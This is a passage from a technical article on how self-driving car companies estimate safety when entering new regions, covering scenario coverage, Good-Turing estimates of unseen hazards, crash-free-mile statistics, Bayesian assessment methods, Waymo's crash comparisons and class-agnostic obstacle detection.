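| Kangaroo crossings, on the list | 18% | 87% |
| Following another vehicle, on the list | 18% | 0.4% |
| Kangaroo crossings, not on the list | 18% | 0% |

Random driving in the home cities would also miss kangaroos. But 10,000 miles around Canberra would include about ten kangaroo crossings, so the engineers would almost certainly learn that their list was incomplete, even if the car handled all ten. They could then add the crossing to the list and test the car on it a hundred times. The company gains more from using both methods than from choosing one, because engineers can find missing scenarios by driving and then test whether the car handles them.

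Finding more faults does not always make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could fix dozens of them and barely change the pfs. Random driving tends to find the frequent faults first, but for a local hazard, frequency has to be measured in the place where the cars will operate.

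### When the tests run in a simulator

Most targeted tests take place in simulation, where hitting an animal does no harm. The results are useful only if the car fails about as often in simulation as it would on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this by running comparable scenarios in both, and they illustrate the check with invented numbers, counting near misses as failures.

On the road, 17 of 500 scenarios produce a near miss, a rate of 3.4 per cent. In the simulator, 45 of 2,000 do, or 2.25 per cent. The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91 per cent. More runs can't correct a biased simulator, so the testers improve it, record 58 near misses in another 2,000 runs, and reach 95 per cent confidence.

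They then run 50,000 scenarios and estimate the near-miss rate at 2.83 per cent, plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in the simulator. The check allowed the simulator and the road to differ by two percentage points, more than ten times that margin.

The method becomes much weaker for rare failures. If a kangaroo crosses in one of every 1,000 scenarios on average, a sample of 500 real scenarios from Canberra has a 61 per cent chance of containing no kangaroos. A simulator without kangaroos could then match the road data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small, unrepresentative sample can lead to a simulator with similar gaps being certified, and say that the developer also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics. They add that a simulator can match the overall failure rate while producing quite different failures.

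Simulation can still replace a great deal of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the road testing needed to estimate residual risk. They found several promising, but all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

### Estimating what the tests have not met

A company can't list the types of scenario it has never seen, but it can estimate how often it will meet one. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *N* is the number of observations and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is

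*N*<sub>1</sub>/*N*.

This is because removing one observation from the data removes its type only if that observation was the sole example. The share of observations for which this is true is *N*<sub>1</sub>/*N*, which approximates how often a fresh observation will be of a type not yet in the data.

Suppose the company has sorted 200,000 scenarios from its home cities into types, and 40 types appear only once. The estimate is 40/200,000, so about one scenario in 5,000 should be of a new type. This estimate is useful for another month of driving in the same cities. In Canberra, however, kangaroo crossings alone would produce one unfamiliar scenario in every 1,000, five times the estimate for all unseen types together.

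The formula applies only when the next observation comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and the company has moved to a place with a different distribution. A change of season or time of day has the same effect.

The estimate also assumes that observations are independent, which floods violate because they arrive in clusters. If twelve cars meet deep water in the same storm, "flooded road" appears in the data twelve times and adds nothing to *N*<sub>1</sub>. Counting each storm once would give a more accurate figure. The result depends, too, on how finely the engineers define types, because a kangaroo is not new if they classify it as "animal". The estimate covers how often new types appear but not how dangerous they are.

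*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary unseen category with a chosen frequency and calculates how much data would be needed to observe every category, including that one, with a given confidence. Observing a single category that makes up one scenario in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 3,000 scenarios, and covering many categories at once requires more. Twenty test cars driving 150 miles each would collect 3,000 scenarios in Canberra in a day, and even millions of scenarios from Phoenix would not replace that local data.

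### A heavy tail of surprises

Even if a company tests its cars in the right region, fixing the problems they encounter may improve safety little. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued this since at least 2018. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every problem that appears.

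| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, none are left | 1.01 million miles |

The cars start out equally dangerous. Testing and fixing can make the car that faces 100 kinds of surprise safe, but a billion miles of testing improves the car that faces 100,000 kinds by 1 per cent. Statisticians call the second car's distribution of surprises heavy-tailed because its rare events are each very unlikely but so numerous that together they account for much of the risk.

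Nobody knows whether real driving has a heavy tail or how heavy it is, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide. But a company could look for signs of one by applying the Good-Turing estimate to its surprises. The estimate takes the share of surprises that are the only example of their kind as the chance that the next will be of a new kind. If 1,000 surprises in a billion miles came from 100 possible kinds, hardly any kind would appear only once. If there were 100,000 possible kinds, about 990 of the surprises would be the only example of their kind, so the next would have a 99 per cent chance of being new.

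Some rare hazards may be ordinary things in unusual combinations. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so a list that counts each of them separately would show full coverage. Testing pairs helps only if the list also includes whether the pole is fixed or held.

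Koopman's argument applies less strongly to local hazards than to hazards that are rare everywhere. Kangaroos are rare in the data of a fleet that drives mostly in America, but in Canberra one turns up every thousand miles. A company can get enough examples of a local hazard by collecting data where it is common, which it can't do for a sofa that falls off a lorry once in a billion miles. However, each new region may bring its own local hazards and require more data collection.

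*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that vehicles must be robust to novelty and must detect when they face a surprise. Companies already rely partly on remote staff to resolve confusing situations. As Koopman notes, that works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A further difficulty is that a car can detect possible danger and still drive on, as the San Antonio car did.

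### What coverage is good for

Coverage is still useful, because the Canberra company has to decide whether to open before it has any crash record there. Weissensteiner and Stettinger distinguish leading measures, which are available before deployment, from lagging ones such as crash rates, which come afterwards. Coverage is a leading measure. They also argue that searching only for failures, however useful during development, doesn't support a general statement about how a vehicle performs across its ODD.

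This partly conflicts with the view of Zhao and colleagues, who consider scenario testing better suited to finding faults and random driving better suited to deciding whether a system is ready. The two views are closer when engineers attach frequencies to the scenarios. Weissensteiner and Stettinger use distributions estimated from recorded traffic and propose acceptance criteria that include the error from dividing values into bands. Their approach comes closer to estimating residual risk than a plain count of scenarios does, provided the traffic was recorded where the cars will drive.

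Coverage also shows where evidence is lacking. When the Canberra engineers added hopping, their coverage figure dropped to a third, which showed them that 14,400 combinations had not been tested. The figure misleads mainly when the company reports it without the list of attributes.

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, describes a protocol for reporting such gaps called RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage). Hüger first asks a language model for conditions in which a pedestrian detector might fail. Engineers review the suggestions and turn them into "slices", subsets of the data such as night scenes or people partly hidden by vehicles. Each slice gets a weight that rises with the severity of a miss, the likelihood of the condition, the difficulty of detection and the danger of relying too much on the system. The engineers then examine the images with the highest total weight and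 report which slices still have too few images.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from a car's front camera, using three methods to choose 200 for examination. An image counted as a "critical failure" if the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it and it belonged to at least one slice.

| How the 200 images were chosen | Images with a critical failure |
|---|---|
| At random | 34.0% |
| By simple rules written by a person | 35.0% |
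| By RISC's risk score | 98.5% |

The definition explains much of the difference. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so misses in them could not count. A typical random sample could therefore score at most about 37 per cent, even if the detector failed in every image. The detector was also small and missed 95.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the random sample, so nearly any image with people in it would reveal a failure. The experiment shows that RISC directs effort towards the conditions on its list, but not that it finds nearly three times as many dangerous faults overall. Hüger warns against reading the score as a general measure of performance.

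The method is also partly circular, because the software used a detector's own output to identify small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector detected nobody, the image went into none of those slices, and the miss did not count unless the image was also dark, blurred or full of glare. Using a kangaroo detector to sort its own test images would create the same weakness.

RISC's reporting rule is probably its most useful part for a safety case. Only two of the 1,000 images counted as night scenes and three as glare, so no selection method could have tested those conditions properly. The developer still publishes the score but has to say that the evidence for night and glare is weak. In Canberra, the developer would have to report next to the average that there were no examples of kangaroos, but only if someone had made kangaroos a slice.

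### Can software supply the missing hazard?

Once engineers know of a gap, generative models can help fill it. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a written description for this purpose. Generating such scenes could spare a company months of waiting for a rare event. But engineers can measure a gap only in a category that someone has already listed.

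In February, Waymo (2026) described a more ambitious simulator, its World Model, which produces matching camera and lidar data. Because it builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, it can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. The published examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant floodwater with floating furniture. Engineers control the simulation with written prompts, road layouts and the car's movements.

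Two months later, a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. The incident shows that being able to render a hazard is only a small part of testing for it. A useful flood test would also need realistic depth and current, a fast road, and a pass criterion that requires the car to do more than slow down. Waymo has not said whether it tested its cars on comparable floods or what counted as a pass, so the incident doesn't show that the simulator was at fault.

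The World Model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record. For local hazards, this may be more useful than the simulated elephant. Canberra drivers must have plenty of footage of kangaroos, and perhaps some of flooded crossings, so a company could simulate these hazards from real footage instead of inventing them. It would still need to check that the simulated lidar responds to a hopping animal as the real sensor does.

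AI agents can also choose the test scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote the layouts and another criticised them. After each simulation, the program prompted for similar layouts if the robot had done badly and different ones if it had done well. The researchers generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random methods, then ran each layout 50 times.

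The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the agents' layouts than in the random ones, but the agents' layouts covered the room less evenly, with obstacles concentrated along eight compass directions. A coverage score based on obstacle positions would have been lower for the tests that exposed more failures. The agents usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most they were allowed, so part of their success may come from crowding the room. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods, with random layouts for breadth and the agents' layouts for difficult cases.

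The robot scored worst on a layout with a dense cluster of obstacles near its starting point. The researchers had prompted the agents for complex obstacle patterns and walls, and they give a focus on dense clusters as an example of an instruction that the agents turn into a layout. The agents therefore did not come up with this kind of hazard on their own, but they did work out specific arrangements that gave the robot trouble. They could not have proposed an obstacle that hops, because the layout format allowed only stationary obstacles and tiles. The researchers say that moving hazards would require an extended format.

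Language models are less restricted when they list hazards in plain words. Hüger's prompt asked about cities in Germany, and the suggestions included night, glare and people hidden behind vehicles. If the Canberra company asked the same question about Canberra, a current model would almost certainly mention kangaroos, because people have written so much about them. The company would then be better off than a team that had never thought to ask. Koopman expects generative AI to help with unusual combinations, but probably not to solve the problem.

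If only the council's maintenance crew has noticed that a particular dip in a road floods after a storm, the model is less likely to identify it. The company would have to ask the crew, then add a way to describe moving water to its test format.

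## Can safe miles in one region vouch for another?

A company that can't list every hazard in Canberra can still point to its robotaxis' record elsewhere. Millions of miles in American cities without a serious crash are some evidence that the cars will drive safely in Canberra, because most of what a car meets there is also on the roads of Phoenix. But a crash record averages over hazards, and their frequencies differ between the two cities, so the record doesn't establish that the cars will drive safely anywhere, though the company's board may feel that it does.

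### What crash-free miles can prove

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Let *F* be the chance of a crash in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving *N* miles without a crash is then (1 − *F*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If that chance is 5 per cent or less, a crash-free run would be surprising, so testers can reject that value of *F*, and anything higher, with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives

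*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *F*) is about −*F* when *F* is small. This is the rule of three: *N* crash-free miles support a crash rate below about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence. The phrase does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being that low. It means that a car with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run.

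American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its car does no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a similar fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could support a claim about them if the car injures nobody. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

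### A local hazard inside the average

The rule of three has no term for where the cars drove. Suppose a car meets loose cattle on the road once per 10 million miles in the company's home cities, and half of these encounters end in a crash. Cattle then cause one crash per 20 million miles. In 10 million test miles, the company should expect an average of 0.5 cattle crashes, and it has a 61 per cent chance (*e*<sup>−0.5</sup>) of seeing none. If it has no other crashes, the rule supports a crash rate below 3 per 10 million miles.

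The company then expands to a farming district where its cars meet cattle every 10,000 miles. Half the encounters still end in a crash, so cattle now cause 5 crashes per 100,000 miles, about 170 times the bound. The statistics were correct for the home cities, where the true rate was well under the bound, but they did not apply to a place where cattle are a thousand times as common.

Driving more miles in the home region helps only up to a point. In 100 million miles, the company's cars would probably meet cattle about ten times and would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one crash. Its engineers would therefore learn that the car handles cattle badly, but they still wouldn't know how many cattle roam the new district.

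Driving in the new district is far more informative than driving elsewhere. If the cars would crash there once every 20,000 miles on average, 60,000 miles of local driving would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash. Twenty test cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in twenty days. Safety drivers would presumably prevent most of the crashes, so the engineers would have to examine each intervention and judge what the car would have done alone.

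### Starting from what the engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what the engineers learned before the road tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes about the crash rate before seeing the data, and updates it as miles accumulate. When crashes are very rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one.

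The conservative version requires less information from the assessor, who states only a safety goal, a degree of confidence that the car already meets it, and the lowest physically possible crash rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst on any car. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through the case of fatal crashes. The claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, and the goal is to be 100 times safer. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident that they have met the goal. The worst prior puts that 90 per cent exactly at the goal and the other 10 per cent at the human rate, where clean miles take longest to rule it out. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and have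 to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence. After *n* miles without a death they are

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × *e*<sup>(*p* − *ε*)*n*</sup>,

where *θ* is the starting confidence, *p* the human fatality rate and *ε* the goal. This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock's method requires. If the engineers are only 10 per cent confident at the start, the distance rises to 476 million miles.

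The starting confidence therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations and, above all, on simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. But that evidence may be specific to one region too. A subsystem that stops the car when it detects an obstacle deserves less confidence in a region where the worst hazard is muddy water across the road, which it may not detect.

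### From City A to City B

The 2020 paper also considers moving a car between cities. The car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe there as human drivers. The company wants to make the same claim for City B, and has some confidence that the car will be no less safe there than in City A.

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A | Further miles without a death needed in City B |
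|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the required distance. With 20 per cent of doubt, City B needs more than twice the distance that City A did, which looks paradoxical because the company now has more evidence than when it started. Zhao and colleagues explain that the engineers had strong direct confidence in the safety goal in City A, whereas in City B they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse than City A.

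More driving in City A barely helps. According to the paper's formula, a company with 80 per cent confidence would need about 194 million miles in City B if it had never driven in City A. The most helpful record in City A lowers that to about 160 million, and further clean miles there start to raise it again. This is because the worst-case prior includes a 20 per cent chance that the car is almost perfect in City A and just misses the target in City B. Miles without a death in City A are what we would expect if that were true, so they can't be evidence against it.

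A car with an undiscovered local hazard is in that position. It performs excellently at home because the hazard is absent there, so we would expect clean miles at home whether or not the hazard exists elsewhere. The method shows explicitly how this doubt affects the result, but the company has to decide how much doubt to assume. A team that has never heard of kangaroos might enter 99 per cent confidence in good faith.

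The same mathematics applies when the software changes instead of the city. A fleet total that pools several years of driving already combines miles from many software versions.

### Splitting the miles by condition

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025), Peter Popov objects to using one crash rate for all miles. He divides the ODD into separate operating conditions, such as motorway driving in sunshine or city driving in rain. To calculate the probability of failure per mile (pfm), the chance that a randomly chosen mile contains a crash, he multiplies each condition's share of the miles by its chance of a crash per mile and adds the results, as in the weighted sum for scenario tests. He treats both the shares and the crash probabilities as uncertain and updates both from road data.

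He models the shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertain proportions that add up to one. His example has five conditions with parameters 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10. These behave like 100 miles already counted, so the expected share of condition 3 is 40 per cent. He models each crash probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave roughly like counts of crashes and crash-free miles. The distribution for condition 1, Beta(2, 299), has a mean of 2/301, or 0.0066. The other four are Beta(2, 800), Beta(2, 1500), Beta(2, 1000) and Beta(1, 400).

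One of the cars in the example then drives 100 miles without a crash, mostly in conditions 1 and 2. The update adds the miles driven in each condition to that condition's Dirichlet parameter and to the second parameter of its Beta distribution.

| Condition | Share before | Miles driven | Share after | Mean crash probability before | Mean crash probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45 | 27.5% | 0.0066 | 0.0058 |
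| 2 | 10% | 30 | 20% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 40% | 7 | 23.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 30% | 9 | 19.5% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 10% | 9 | 9.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

The mean pfm rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0030, although the car has had no crash and every condition now looks at least slightly safer than before. It rises because the expected share of condition 1, the most dangerous of the five, has nearly tripled. If the shares had not changed, the crash-free miles would have lowered the mean to about 0.0022.

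Popov calls the examples in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) contrived, and their numbers are far from realistic. A probability of failure per mile (pfm) of 0.0023 means a crash about every 435 miles. The prior on the shares carries only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so a single day's driving can overturn it. Popov reports that the crash databases he examined in America, Britain and Germany were not detailed enough for him to try the method on real data.

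A company preparing to open in a new place faces a further difficulty, because the calculation treats the test car's route as evidence of where the car will later drive. If the Canberra engineers send their cars to the reserves at dusk to look for kangaroos, they will inflate the share of dusk driving and with it the estimated risk. They should use the test miles to estimate the crash probabilities, and take the share of each driving condition from a forecast of where passengers will travel. Popov's second paper allows this kind of separation, since each car estimates its own mix of conditions from its own driving and takes the crash probabilities from the whole fleet's data.

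### The dispute over conservative inference

Popov's criticism also applies to conservative Bayesian inference, because it too uses a single rate and doesn't account for a change in the mix of conditions. He compares it with his own model on a fleet of five cars that drives 500 miles without a crash, again spending more time in dangerous conditions than the prior implied. Conservative inference gives the more optimistic result, with 2.8 per cent confidence that the pfm is below 0.001, compared with 2.3 per cent from his model.

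That gap is small, as Popov acknowledges. He reports larger gaps for looser targets, but they are less persuasive. For a target of 0.002, his calculation places 41 per cent of the prior belief at a pfm of 0.001, whereas his original prior has under 3 per cent at or below that value.

He also finds the method too harsh once crashes occur. After two crashes in the same 500 miles, it gives about 0.003 per cent confidence that the pfm is below 0.002, compared with 34 per cent in his model. The worst prior now puts all the favourable belief at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, here one crash in 100,000 miles, and two crashes in 500 miles nearly rule out that rate.

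Zhao and colleagues reply to the charge of harshness that an assessor with grounds for a more detailed belief can add it as a further constraint, which makes the result less pessimistic. Without such grounds, a complete prior would contain assumptions that nobody can defend, and those assumptions could determine the result when the data contain few or no crashes. Popov's own model needs a complete prior for every condition, plus one for the shares.

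One of the method's developers added two points in its favour in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list. First, nobody would build a self-driving car without abundant precautions, so it is realistic to ask what road miles add to earlier confidence. Second, it is useful to check a claim under the most favourable assumption, that nothing changes between testing and use, because some claims of great safety fail even then.

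That last argument is sound, but it can only rule claims out. A claim that fails even when the environment stays the same will also fail in Canberra, but passing that test doesn't show that the claim holds there. "Conservative" describes the choice of prior, which doesn't protect against a change of environment unless the assessor models that change, as the City B calculation does.

The two approaches also make opposite assumptions about how evidence carries over from one condition to another. Popov treats the crash probabilities as independent, so a million clean miles in sunshine are no evidence of safety in rain. He points out that a single rate counts a mile in any condition as a mile in all of them. The real dependence must lie between these extremes, because a faulty brake controller would cause crashes in both Phoenix and Canberra, while a fault triggered by hopping kangaroos would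 appear only in Canberra. Popov suggests modelling the dependence, but he leaves open how an assessor would find credible numbers for it.

### Reweighting the record for a new region

The keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) describes a practical advantage of keeping conditions separate. A company planning to enter a new area can keep its crash probability estimate for each condition and replace the conditions' shares with those it expects there. The company can then see, before it opens, whether the new total is too high.

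In his example with five conditions, one profile has 10 per cent of miles in condition 1 and 40 per cent in condition 3, which gives a mean pfm of 0.0023. Swapping those two shares raises the mean by about 70 per cent, to 0.0039, even though the car is the same. The calculation also shows where more testing would help most. If the new area has much more night driving in rain and the company has few such miles, it can concentrate its tests on those conditions instead of starting again.

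The proposal works only if the miles within each condition are alike. Suppose the company divides its driving into city streets, with 1 crash per million miles, and rural roads, with 2. At home, 90 per cent of its miles are city and 10 per cent are rural, which gives 1.1 crashes per million miles. In the farming district it expects 30 per cent rural driving, so the reweighted estimate is 1.3. But the cattle there cause 50 crashes per million miles, so the true total is about 51. The reweighting accounts for the larger share of rural driving but not for the cattle, because the rural roads at home had almost none.

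Adding a condition called "cattle on the road" would fix the estimate. The company could then look up how often cattle get loose in the district, and would find that it had almost no data on how the car responds to them, which would show it what to test. But someone has to define the condition first. Until a hazard is named, its miles are counted under some other condition with a reassuringly low crash rate.

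Popov accepts that describing every operating condition seems infeasible and that unknown hazards will remain. He also warns that even a known condition may get too little attention if it is rare, because a company judged on its average can raise its score fastest by improving common, easy driving. He gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose risk assessment had considered tsunamis but rated an extreme one as so unlikely that a very high seawall seemed unnecessary.

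### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes the most extensive real comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas, which do not include San Antonio. The table shows the number of vehicles involved in crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
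|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Overall, there were 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the benchmark predicts, roughly 3 instead of 58. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

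The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo raises the injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it also divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. If Waymo's cars drive half their miles downtown, the downtown crash rate gets half the weight in the benchmark.

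This resembles Popov's sum, with cells on a map as the operating conditions, but it adjusts the human rate and leaves the car's rate unchanged. The adjustment matters a good deal for fairness because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, which is why Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. Benchmarks also change over time. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) earlier reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for people, based on 7.14 million miles in three cities. The human figure has since risen by a third, presumably more because of changes in the cities and the adjustment than because of changes in how people drive.

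These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets. They also suggest that average safety carries over between such cities. If Waymo's injury crash rate in each city had matched the combined rate of the other four areas, it would have had about 6 injury crashes in Atlanta and 14 in Austin. It actually had about 7 and 11, respectively. Its safety record therefore held up in new cities, at least for injury crashes in these five areas.

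Some of the city figures rest on too few miles to show that Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there. By the rule of three, 8.6 million miles without a serious crash give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet only as safe as average drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time. The equivalent result in Los Angeles, over 67 million miles, is convincing. Waymo says it has not driven enough to make a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

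The comparison provides much less evidence about local hazards. Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections or with cyclists, and none is specific to animals or floods. The five areas get little or no snow. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although it knows crash rates are higher late at night. The miles relevant to an animal that crosses at dusk in winter are a small and unidentified part of the total.

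A good average could also obscure a serious local hazard. If flooded roads in Austin had caused one extra injury crash per 10 million miles, Waymo would have had about 13 injury crashes there instead of 11, and the reduction would have been 81 per cent instead of 84. The injury figures also exclude failures that injure no one, so they would have omitted the empty car that floodwater swept into Salado Creek even if they had covered San Antonio.

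Waymo relies on its safety case, rather than on crash rates alone, to show that its cars are safe enough. It treats the crash data as a later check that builds confidence that the same process will give similar results in new areas. This is a better argument than applying safe miles from one region directly to another, because the process includes looking for local differences before service opens. But the evidence for the process comes mostly from ordinary crashes on ordinary streets. Testing how well the process finds local hazards would require Waymo to publish how often its cars met each one, including the times when nothing went wrong.

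## Can a vehicle avoid an obstacle it was never trained to recognise?

A car can avoid a kangaroo without being able to recognise one. If its sensors detect something solid in the lane, it can brake, whether the object is a kangaroo, a cow or a fridge. Engineers call this class-agnostic detection, because the software looks for obstacles without sorting them into classes. If it worked perfectly, the Canberra company would need to know much less about which animals live there.

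### From distance to braking

The car starts by measuring how far away things are, using methods that don't require an object to touch the ground. Lidar and radar time the return of their own signals, and radar also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the signal's frequency. A stereo camera compares an object's position in pictures from two side-by-side lenses. If the lenses are *B* metres apart, the focal length is *f* pixels and the object shifts by *s* pixels between the pictures, its distance is *fB*/*s*. With *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.3, an object 40 metres away shifts by 7.5 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate to 35 or 46 metres.

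The software then builds a map of occupied space. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto. When a laser pulse returns from a point, the space between the car and that point must be empty, so the software marks it as free and marks a short stretch just behind the point as occupied. This produces training data without anyone labelling objects.

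Because the road also reflects lidar pulses, the software has to separate surfaces the car can drive on from obstacles. It fits a small plane to each patch of ground and measures each lidar point's height above it. For low objects that lidar may miss, it uses depths and surface angles estimated from camera images. A network trained on this data predicts which parts of space objects will occupy over the next few moments, whether they block the path and how they are moving. The planning software can then brake if an obstacle overlaps the strip of road the car is about to cover.

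### What changes for the kangaroo

Lidar measures the distance to a hopping kangaroo directly, so the hop does not cause the distance error that Volvo reported. The kangaroo's changing outline, the other difficulty Volvo reported, matters much less because the software does not have to match it to a known animal. A kangaroo in mid-hop has empty space beneath it, but it is still below the height of the car's roof, so the planner should treat it as an obstacle.

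This is a good answer to the recognition problem, provided the sensors detect the animal. A car that relies on cameras still needs enough contrast to measure anything, which is the problem behind Tesla's night limit.

A car that detects obstacles without identifying them can still hit them, because it brakes only for something in its path or about to enter it. It would not slow down for a kangaroo grazing beside the lane, and if the kangaroo bolts into the road, the car may have too little distance left to stop. A car that had identified the animal could have slowed down beforehand.

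Identifying cattle also helps after the first animal has crossed. Cattle often follow one another, but software that tracks only occupied space does not account for this, so the car may move off as soon as the lane is empty and encounter the next cow.

A plastic bag and a rock of the same size can return similar lidar signals. Hitting the bag is harmless, but braking hard for it in heavy traffic may cause a crash.

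Class-agnostic detection helps least with floods. Water lies flat, so a method that detects objects rising above the road surface may well classify it as road. Still water also reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor, which leaves gaps in the data. Software that identifies water still has to judge its depth and respond safely, as the San Antonio car failed to do.

### The cost of false alarms

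Suppose the Canberra company makes its cars brake hard for anything that might be solid. They meet a large animal once per 1,000 miles, but also brake needlessly for steam, bags and sensor noise once per 100 miles. If one in 1,000 of these needless stops causes a rear-end crash, they add one crash per 100,000 miles. Kangaroos caused crashes at the same rate in the first section's example, so the sensitive setting doesn't reduce total crashes even if it prevents every kangaroo crash.

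In the company's home cities, where large animals are a thousand times rarer, this setting would cause a thousand times as many crashes as it prevented, so a less sensitive setting is better there. If the company uses the less sensitive setting in Canberra, its cars may ignore too many faint signals from kangaroos. Class-agnostic detection therefore still has to be tuned to how common large animals are locally, even though it doesn't need to identify them.

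### Tests with chairs and surfboards

Most published tests pose a slightly different problem, which is to mark the parts of a scene that belong to none of the classes in the training data. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 lidar sequences with unexpected objects on the road. They staged 68 on quiet roads, using objects such as a chair, a computer monitor and a surfboard. A scan contains around 100,000 points, and typically only a few dozen belong to the object. The scores cover only objects within 50 metres that have at least five points.

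*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) greatly improved on the 2025 results. Its network trained on artificial obstacles made by raising random patches of road into lumps. The table's last column is calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Method, on the STU test set | Average precision | Normal points flagged when catching 95% of unexpected ones | Objects found | False objects per object found |
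|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score of one network (2025) | 1.0 | 81.5% | 26% | 89 |
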